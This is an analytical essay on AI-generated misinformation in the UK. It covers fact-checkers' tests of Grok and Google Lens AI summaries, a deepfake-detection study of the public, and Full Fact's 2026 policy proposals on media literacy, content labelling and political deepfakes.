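Many people now ask a chatbot whether a picture is real, or read the AI summary at the top of a search page. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) tested these summaries on screenshots from misleading videos the charity had already checked. For at least ten clips, the summary failed to recognise fake material or made another false claim. In four cases it repeated the false claim circulating on social media. In one of these, the summary said a video of a crowded beach, apparently in Goa, showed Dover,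 matching posts about asylum seekers.

Other summaries were strange. Some described the aircraft in an almost certainly AI-generated clip of destroyed Russian warplanes as American F-82s, which went out of service in 1953. For two video game frames taken moments apart, one summary described an anti-rocket gun and the other a SpaceX launch.

Google told Full Fact that the visual search results were at fault, not the summaries themselves. The search finds web pages and posts that show the same picture with a false caption, and the summary draws on that caption. If that is right, the summary is least reliable when a false claim has spread widely and nobody has corrected it yet, which is when people look it up. Google Lens is still useful for finding earlier copies of a picture if the reader scrolls past the summary, opens the results and checks their dates.

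AI chatbots and search summaries still mistake fake images for real ones. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) concerns an AI-generated picture of an injured man in a carriage, which spread after a real train attack that November. Grok's replies described it as apparently a genuine photo, and a Google Lens summary described it as a still from a BBC report. In a longer trial of several chatbots, Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the models it tested misidentified an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. In those cases, they were repeating a human fact check and had been no help until it was published.

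### How well people do unaided

In March 2026 the consumer group Which? (2026) tested 514 people, chosen to represent UK adults. Each watched three videos drawn at random from a set of two deepfakes and two genuine clips, all of which had circulated on social media. Seventy per cent failed to classify all three correctly.

One mistake out of three counted as failure, so the result is better than it sounds. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all three right 12.5% of the time, and 30% of the participants did so. If every judgement were equally difficult and independent of the others, a 30% success rate would mean that people judged each video correctly about two-thirds of the time (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.30). This rough conversion suggests that people were better than chance but far from dependable. The test used only four videos, so a different choice of clips could have changed the result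 considerably.

The more convincing of the two deepfakes was an advertisement supposedly from the chemist Boots. Which? says it identified the video as fake mainly because it hadn't come from Boots' official verified page. Which? also mentions lip-syncing errors, robotic voices and odd shadows as signs of a fake, but it considers checking the profile behind a post more reliable.

The 70% figure doesn't show how often people believed a deepfake and how often they rejected a genuine clip. This matters for guides and courses on spotting fakes, because they can lead people to catch more fakes simply by making them more suspicious of everything.

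In another invented example, a person recognises 60% of fakes and correctly accepts 60% of real images before a course. Afterwards they recognise 80% of fakes but accept only 40% of real images. A test made up entirely of fakes would show an improvement from 60% to 80%. A test with equal numbers of fakes and real images would show no change, since the average is 60% both times. In the earlier set of 1,000 images with 100 fakes, the person would go from 600 correct answers (60 fakes and 540 real images) to 440 (80 and 360), so the course would have made them worse at judging the images they actually see.

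A fair trial of training has to include genuine material and report separately how often people mistake fakes for real and how often they mistake real items for fakes. It shows that people have become better at telling the two apart only if their accuracy on one rises without an equivalent fall on the other.

Advice to look for artefacts seems more likely to produce this kind of blanket suspicion than advice to check sources, because real photographs contain oddities too. Tracing an item can also turn up reasons to believe it, such as the other pictures of Netanyahu's café.

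### Stating a conclusion

Full Fact often says only "likely" or "almost certainly" because in many cases it can't prove beyond all possible doubt that the item isn't real, or that nobody edited or created it digitally in some other way. The rifle with two barrels showed that the item wasn't real, but didn't rule out other digital methods.

The charity's wording therefore varies with the evidence:

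- **"Created using AI"** was its verdict on the picture of Assange, where it had found the likely maker.
- **"Edited or created using Google AI tools"** was its verdict on the hospital picture, where there was a watermark but no record of how the maker had used the tools.
- **"Almost certainly"** was its wording for the captured soldiers, where the case rested on visible errors and an expert's opinion.
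- **"No evidence"** that an item is real was as far as the headline went on the picture of Epstein and Farage, and on the recording of Starmer supposedly swearing. It leaves open the possibility that the item is genuine.

The last wording is easy to misread as "fake", but it is right when a search has found no source and the experts can't agree, as will often happen to an ordinary reader. It also helps to establish whether the claim is true before trying to work out whether AI was used. "There was no attack at the hospital" is more useful to tell a worried relative than "that picture is AI", and in that case there was better evidence for it.

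Full Fact suggests that readers hold off sharing something if they have doubts about it, and it invites them to send in suspected deepfakes through its website or by tagging it on X. The website is probably the better choice, since a public reply or repost can bring a fake more attention. It helps to include a link to the earliest copy found and a note of the other search results, so that the fact checkers don't have to repeat the search.

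## Full Fact's case for media literacy policy

Tracing a single picture can take several minutes, and a social media feed can show someone dozens more in that time. In its June 2026 annual report, Full Fact (2026) accepts that its readers can't do all this checking alone. It says that making individuals fully responsible "imposes unrealistic demands" when regulation is patchy and platforms' incentives don't favour good information. The charity therefore campaigns for better teaching of media literacy, the ability to find, judge and use information from the media and online services. It also wants laws that make technology companies tell people more about what they are looking at.

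### A growing caseload

Full Fact first cites evidence from its own work. It suspected AI involvement in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those from October 2025. It has also compiled a dataset of 238 fact checks since 2023 that involved suspected AI-generated or manipulated content.

| Period | Fact checks | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 0.8 |
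| 2024 | 23 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 137 | 11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | 68 | 17 |

The 2024 figure is the total minus the other periods. October 2025 was unusually busy, well above even the monthly average for early 2026, but the yearly totals grew at a similar rate, roughly sixfold between 2024 and 2025. Full Fact published more than 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, so suspected AI content made up at most 18% of its output that year. In October 2026, Full Fact reported a share of nearly a quarter, which fits the trend.

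These numbers describe what Full Fact chose to write about, and the charity warns that they don't necessarily reflect how common AI-generated content is. The count could rise without any increase in fakes. Fact checkers can now use Google's watermark detector to confirm cases they might once have dropped, and they may pick AI fakes more often because readers find them interesting. A large increase could also go uncounted, because fakes that spread in private messages may never reach a fact checker. The count isn't weighted by audience size either, so a clip with 500 views counts as much as one with five million.

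To estimate prevalence, researchers would need a random sample of what people in the UK see, weighted by views. Only the platforms hold that data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the government power to make them share data with independent researchers, and Full Fact wants it to use that power.

Full Fact also finds that people mislead more often with genuine statistics, statements and events than with fabricated ones. That is a good reason for media literacy lessons to start with where a claim comes from, and to treat AI as one part of the subject.

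### How much harm the fakes could do

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* assesses the possible effects of 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation, including videos, audio, pictures and false statements from chatbots. People across the UK saw them tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The charity carried out the assessment with the University of Westminster, using a model of harm from an earlier four-year research project.

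The researchers first asked whether each item would leave someone with a substantively false understanding or only a narrowly inaccurate one. They put 94 items in the first group and 18 in the second. They then asked whether each item had substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific consequence in one of the model's eight fields, which include social unrest, scams, health and dealings with the police. They judged that 46 items did, while the other 66 had very limited potential or none.

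At least 48 of the items were therefore substantively misleading but unlikely to cause any specific harm. The risks the researchers did see were often diffuse. They judged that 39 of the possible outcomes could affect a large part or all of society, for example by changing attitudes to politics or climate policy. Such effects are much harder to confirm than a scam victim's losses, and the study rates potential harm, so the 46 items are not proven cases of harm.

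Full Fact calls the 112 items a snapshot. Of these, 41% had potential for specific harm, but fact checkers tend to pick content that looks harmful, so the share could be far lower among all AI-generated falsehoods in circulation. The summary nevertheless opens with the statement that more people in the UK now encounter more AI misinformation than ever before, which is probably true but can't be inferred from a selection of 112 items.

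There is less evidence of harm to elections. In 2024 the Government Office for Science brought together a group of experts, who saw no clear sign that deepfakes had meaningfully changed how people in the UK vote, though they noted that causation is hard to establish. Full Fact answers that the government prepares for pandemics and cyberattacks before they happen, and that past elections are a poor guide to future ones because fakes are becoming cheaper and more convincing.

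### What adults and teenagers told pollsters

YouGov polled 2,175 UK adults online for Full Fact on 29 and 30 March 2026. Only 3% said they found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. When asked about the government's response to AI-generated misinformation, 66% thought it was doing too little and 9% thought it was doing the right amount.

The 3% figure counts only the people who chose the most confident answer, and it measures confidence rather than skill. The Which? test suggests that many people who find the task hard still do better than chance.

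The poll's findings on democracy are also self-reported. Eighty per cent of adults were concerned about political misinformation, and 27% of that group, or about 22% of all adults, said the concern had affected how likely they were to vote. When unsure about political information during a campaign, 49% of adults said they would be most likely to search online for more, 27% to use a fact-checking website and 5% to ask an AI tool. The guides recommend searching, so about half the public may mainly need help searching well.

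In November 2025 Full Fact and Internet Matters, an organisation that advises families on online safety, polled 13- to 17-year-olds. Most (78%) said they came across political information online. Of those, 53% felt confident that they could tell whether it was true, but only 36% were confident that others their age could. The gap may reflect overconfidence.

Full Fact considers media literacy policy urgent because the government plans to lower the voting age to 16. In its poll with Internet Matters, 60% of the teenagers said they ignored what politicians and parties say because they didn't know whether they could trust them, and lessons that taught only suspicion could make this worse.

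### The 2026 proposals

Full Fact wants the Department for Education to help schools teach media literacy in many subjects and at every stage. For example, a history class might trace an old photograph, and a science class might trace a health claim. Teachers would learn how to do this in their initial training and in later courses, and find materials on a central website. The lessons would also cover how platforms decide which posts to show. Someone would have to keep the materials current, a job that is easily neglected, as it was with the charity's own 2023 guides.

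The money would be ring-fenced, so officials couldn't divert it. It would also be long-term, because a school can't plan much around a grant that may end next year. Full Fact would spend it mainly on training and staff in schools and other education providers. Parents and carers would also get guidance.

The main proposal for adults is a statutory duty on the largest platforms, search engines and AI systems to support their users' media literacy. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would write a code of practice, and companies would have to provide evidence that their measures worked. Much of this support would be built into the services, where users might see why a post had appeared, whether AI had made or altered it, and how to change their recommendations. This follows Ofcom research, which found that media literacy is most effective when a service's design makes the origin and reliability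 of content visible.

The same kinds of company would also have to label AI-generated content in a consistent and "interoperable" way, so that one company's systems could read another's labels. If someone made a video with an OpenAI tool and posted it on TikTok, TikTok would recognise the information in the file and show a label. Full Fact wants the requirement to be set in statute and to build on SynthID and the C2PA standard for provenance data. Researchers and fact checkers would have access to the system.

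Only 66 of the 238 items in Full Fact's dataset, or 28%, had a visible or hidden watermark. Legally requiring watermarks could raise that share considerably, but it would do least against people who remove them or run freely downloadable models on their own computers. Full Fact acknowledges that partial labelling may only appear to offer protection.

In a guest essay for the Full Fact report, Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS argues that the question "Is this AI or not?" does not distinguish an invented scene from a real photograph that someone has sharpened. During the Iran-Israel war, people online dismissed the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari's authentic pictures as AI-generated and shared fabricated detector results as proof. Alimardani favours provenance data, with duties shared between AI companies, platforms and the makers of cameras and phones. This seems a better model for a law than a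 plain "AI" label, which, like Google's "made or edited" result, would not distinguish invented images from edited ones.

### How the demands have grown since 2024

In 2024, Full Fact focused mainly on the Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates platforms and search engines, mostly in relation to illegal content and harm to children. Full Fact (2024) called on the government to change the Act fundamentally or replace it, so that it would deal with AI effectively. The Press and Journal reported the charity's complaint that the Act explicitly mentions misinformation in only two places, despite promises that it would cover harmful falsehoods such as anti-vaccination content.

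In its next report, Full Fact (2025) warned that many fact-checking organisations might not survive, and strongly disagreed with the US vice-president, JD Vance, who had called misinformation an ugly Soviet-era word. It also concluded that, despite fears about deepfakes, misleading content in the 2024 general election had mostly been political spin, ordinary online misinformation and easily debunked "cheapfakes".

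The 2026 demands are much broader. Full Fact still wants to strengthen the Online Safety Act so that large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to elections and public security. It now wants similar duties for widely used AI systems, including chatbots that the Act doesn't cover. It also proposes a permanent Information Resilience Unit, modelled on the National Cyber Security Centre, to coordinate the official response when false information spreads during an election or emergency.

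### The response so far

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made a similar case in July 2025, calling for stronger coordination within government, sustained funding and more systematic evaluation of media literacy work. In its reply that October, the government agreed that media literacy was important but did not commit to major new duties or long-term funding.

The following month, in its response to a curriculum review, the government supported more media literacy within citizenship. This is progress, but Full Fact wants the skills taught in many subjects. In its Media Literacy Action Plan, the government promises continued coordination, partnerships and work on evidence. Full Fact called the plan "a welcome and constructive step", but in June 2026, after it was published, Full Fact was still asking for ring-fenced money and a statutory duty.

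Ofcom consulted in 2025 on how to promote media literacy, emphasising measurable results and better design of online services. It has limited power to compel companies to act. Before the May 2026 elections, it told them that the Online Safety Act doesn't explicitly identify misinformation as a harm they need to address.

In March 2026, the technology secretary announced a taskforce to explore best practice for labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report due that autumn. Best practice is voluntary, so even good recommendations would fall short of what Full Fact wants unless Parliament made them law.

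### George Freeman and the Representation of the People Bill

Full Fact's clearest example of a gap in the law is a deepfake from October 2025 in which the Conservative MP George Freeman appeared to announce that he was joining Reform UK. Freeman went to the Metropolitan Police, who said the video didn't meet the legal test for a crime (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*).

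The video didn't meet the test for the false communications offence in the Online Safety Act, which requires an intention to cause psychological or physical harm. The offence of making false statements about a candidate didn't apply because the video appeared outside the regulated period around an election. Freeman could have tried to sue for defamation, but Mortimer points out that this is expensive and that the accounts responsible are often anonymous. Making or sharing the deepfake would have been a crime if it had been sexually explicit.

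The Representation of the People Bill, a package of electoral reforms that includes votes at 16, is the most immediate chance to close the gap. It contained nothing on AI-generated political content when ministers introduced it in February 2026. Full Fact asked for stronger rules on political deepfakes, a public library of political adverts and a media literacy duty on platforms, among other changes. Several amendments, including some on regulating online services, fell in the Commons committee because they were outside the Bill's scope.

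Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) records that MPs considered the amended Bill on 2 September. Peers debated it on 14 September and sent it on to its next stage, according to The Cambridge Town Owl's *The Representation of the People Bill* (2026). Even the lower voting age still has opponents. An amendment proposed by Lord Udny-Lister, listed in UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), would keep the voting age at 18 for elections to the Commons.

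On 30 November several peers called for a ban on AI-generated fake video and audio of politicians. The government refused, saying there is no "reliable" way to tell what is real online. Separately, it had said in March that it was considering whether electoral offences should explicitly cover deepfakes.

The government's reason is a fair objection to any law that depends on detecting AI, and Full Fact is itself sceptical that deepfake detection can work at scale. But the charity has asked for transparency about political deepfakes, which is less than a ban. Freeman's case also didn't require a detection tool, because he knew whether he was changing party. Parliament could extend the offence of making false statements to cover statements about sitting MPs outside election periods. A court would then have to decide whether the statement was false and who was responsible for it. Finding an anonymous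 culprit would still be difficult, and the law would need to allow satire.

### Objections to the proposals

Vance complained that people who use the word "misinformation" want to tell others what to think. Full Fact replies that fact checking doesn't restrict debate, and that its proposals deal with how companies' systems work and would not censor individuals. This is convincing for school lessons and for labels that leave a post online, but less so for Full Fact's proposal that platforms give more prominence to "high-quality" information during elections and crises, since someone has to decide what qualifies. Full Fact asks for published criteria and thresholds, which would make those decisions easier to challenge. Its call to regulate misleading political campaigning goes further, because a regulator could end up ruling on politicians' claims during an election. Labelling rules can also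 lead to the removal of legitimate content, as Alimardani says they can in India.

Cost is harder to judge because Full Fact recommends funding without naming a sum. Lessons also take up school time that teachers could spend on something else. The duty on platforms would move some of the expense to companies. The comparison with pandemics and cyberattacks is a reasonable argument for spending something before a crisis, but it doesn't help a minister decide how much.

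Critics can also point out that a course may raise scores on the day but make no difference a year later. Full Fact's recommendations deal with this only in part. They would require companies to prove that their media literacy measures worked, but they set no similar test for the guidance, training and resources proposed for schools. The government could introduce the lessons in some schools before others and test pupils from both groups a year later, on genuine items as well as fakes. This would cost little compared with a national programme and would show whether the programme was worth continuing.

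Full Fact runs courses and workshops, so it could benefit from public money for training. Its training manager wrote its October article on the rise in AI fakes. Full Fact also proposes its own framework as the basis for a national response to information incidents, and wants accredited fact checkers to have access to platform data. However, it says that media literacy is no substitute for regulation, and many of its proposals would bring it no training income. Some could even cost it money, because the new duties would fall on Meta, one of its largest funders. Google, which would also face them, has already stopped funding the charity. The conflict of interest is most serious for the schools programme, and the simplest safeguard would be to have another organisation or person evaluate that programme.
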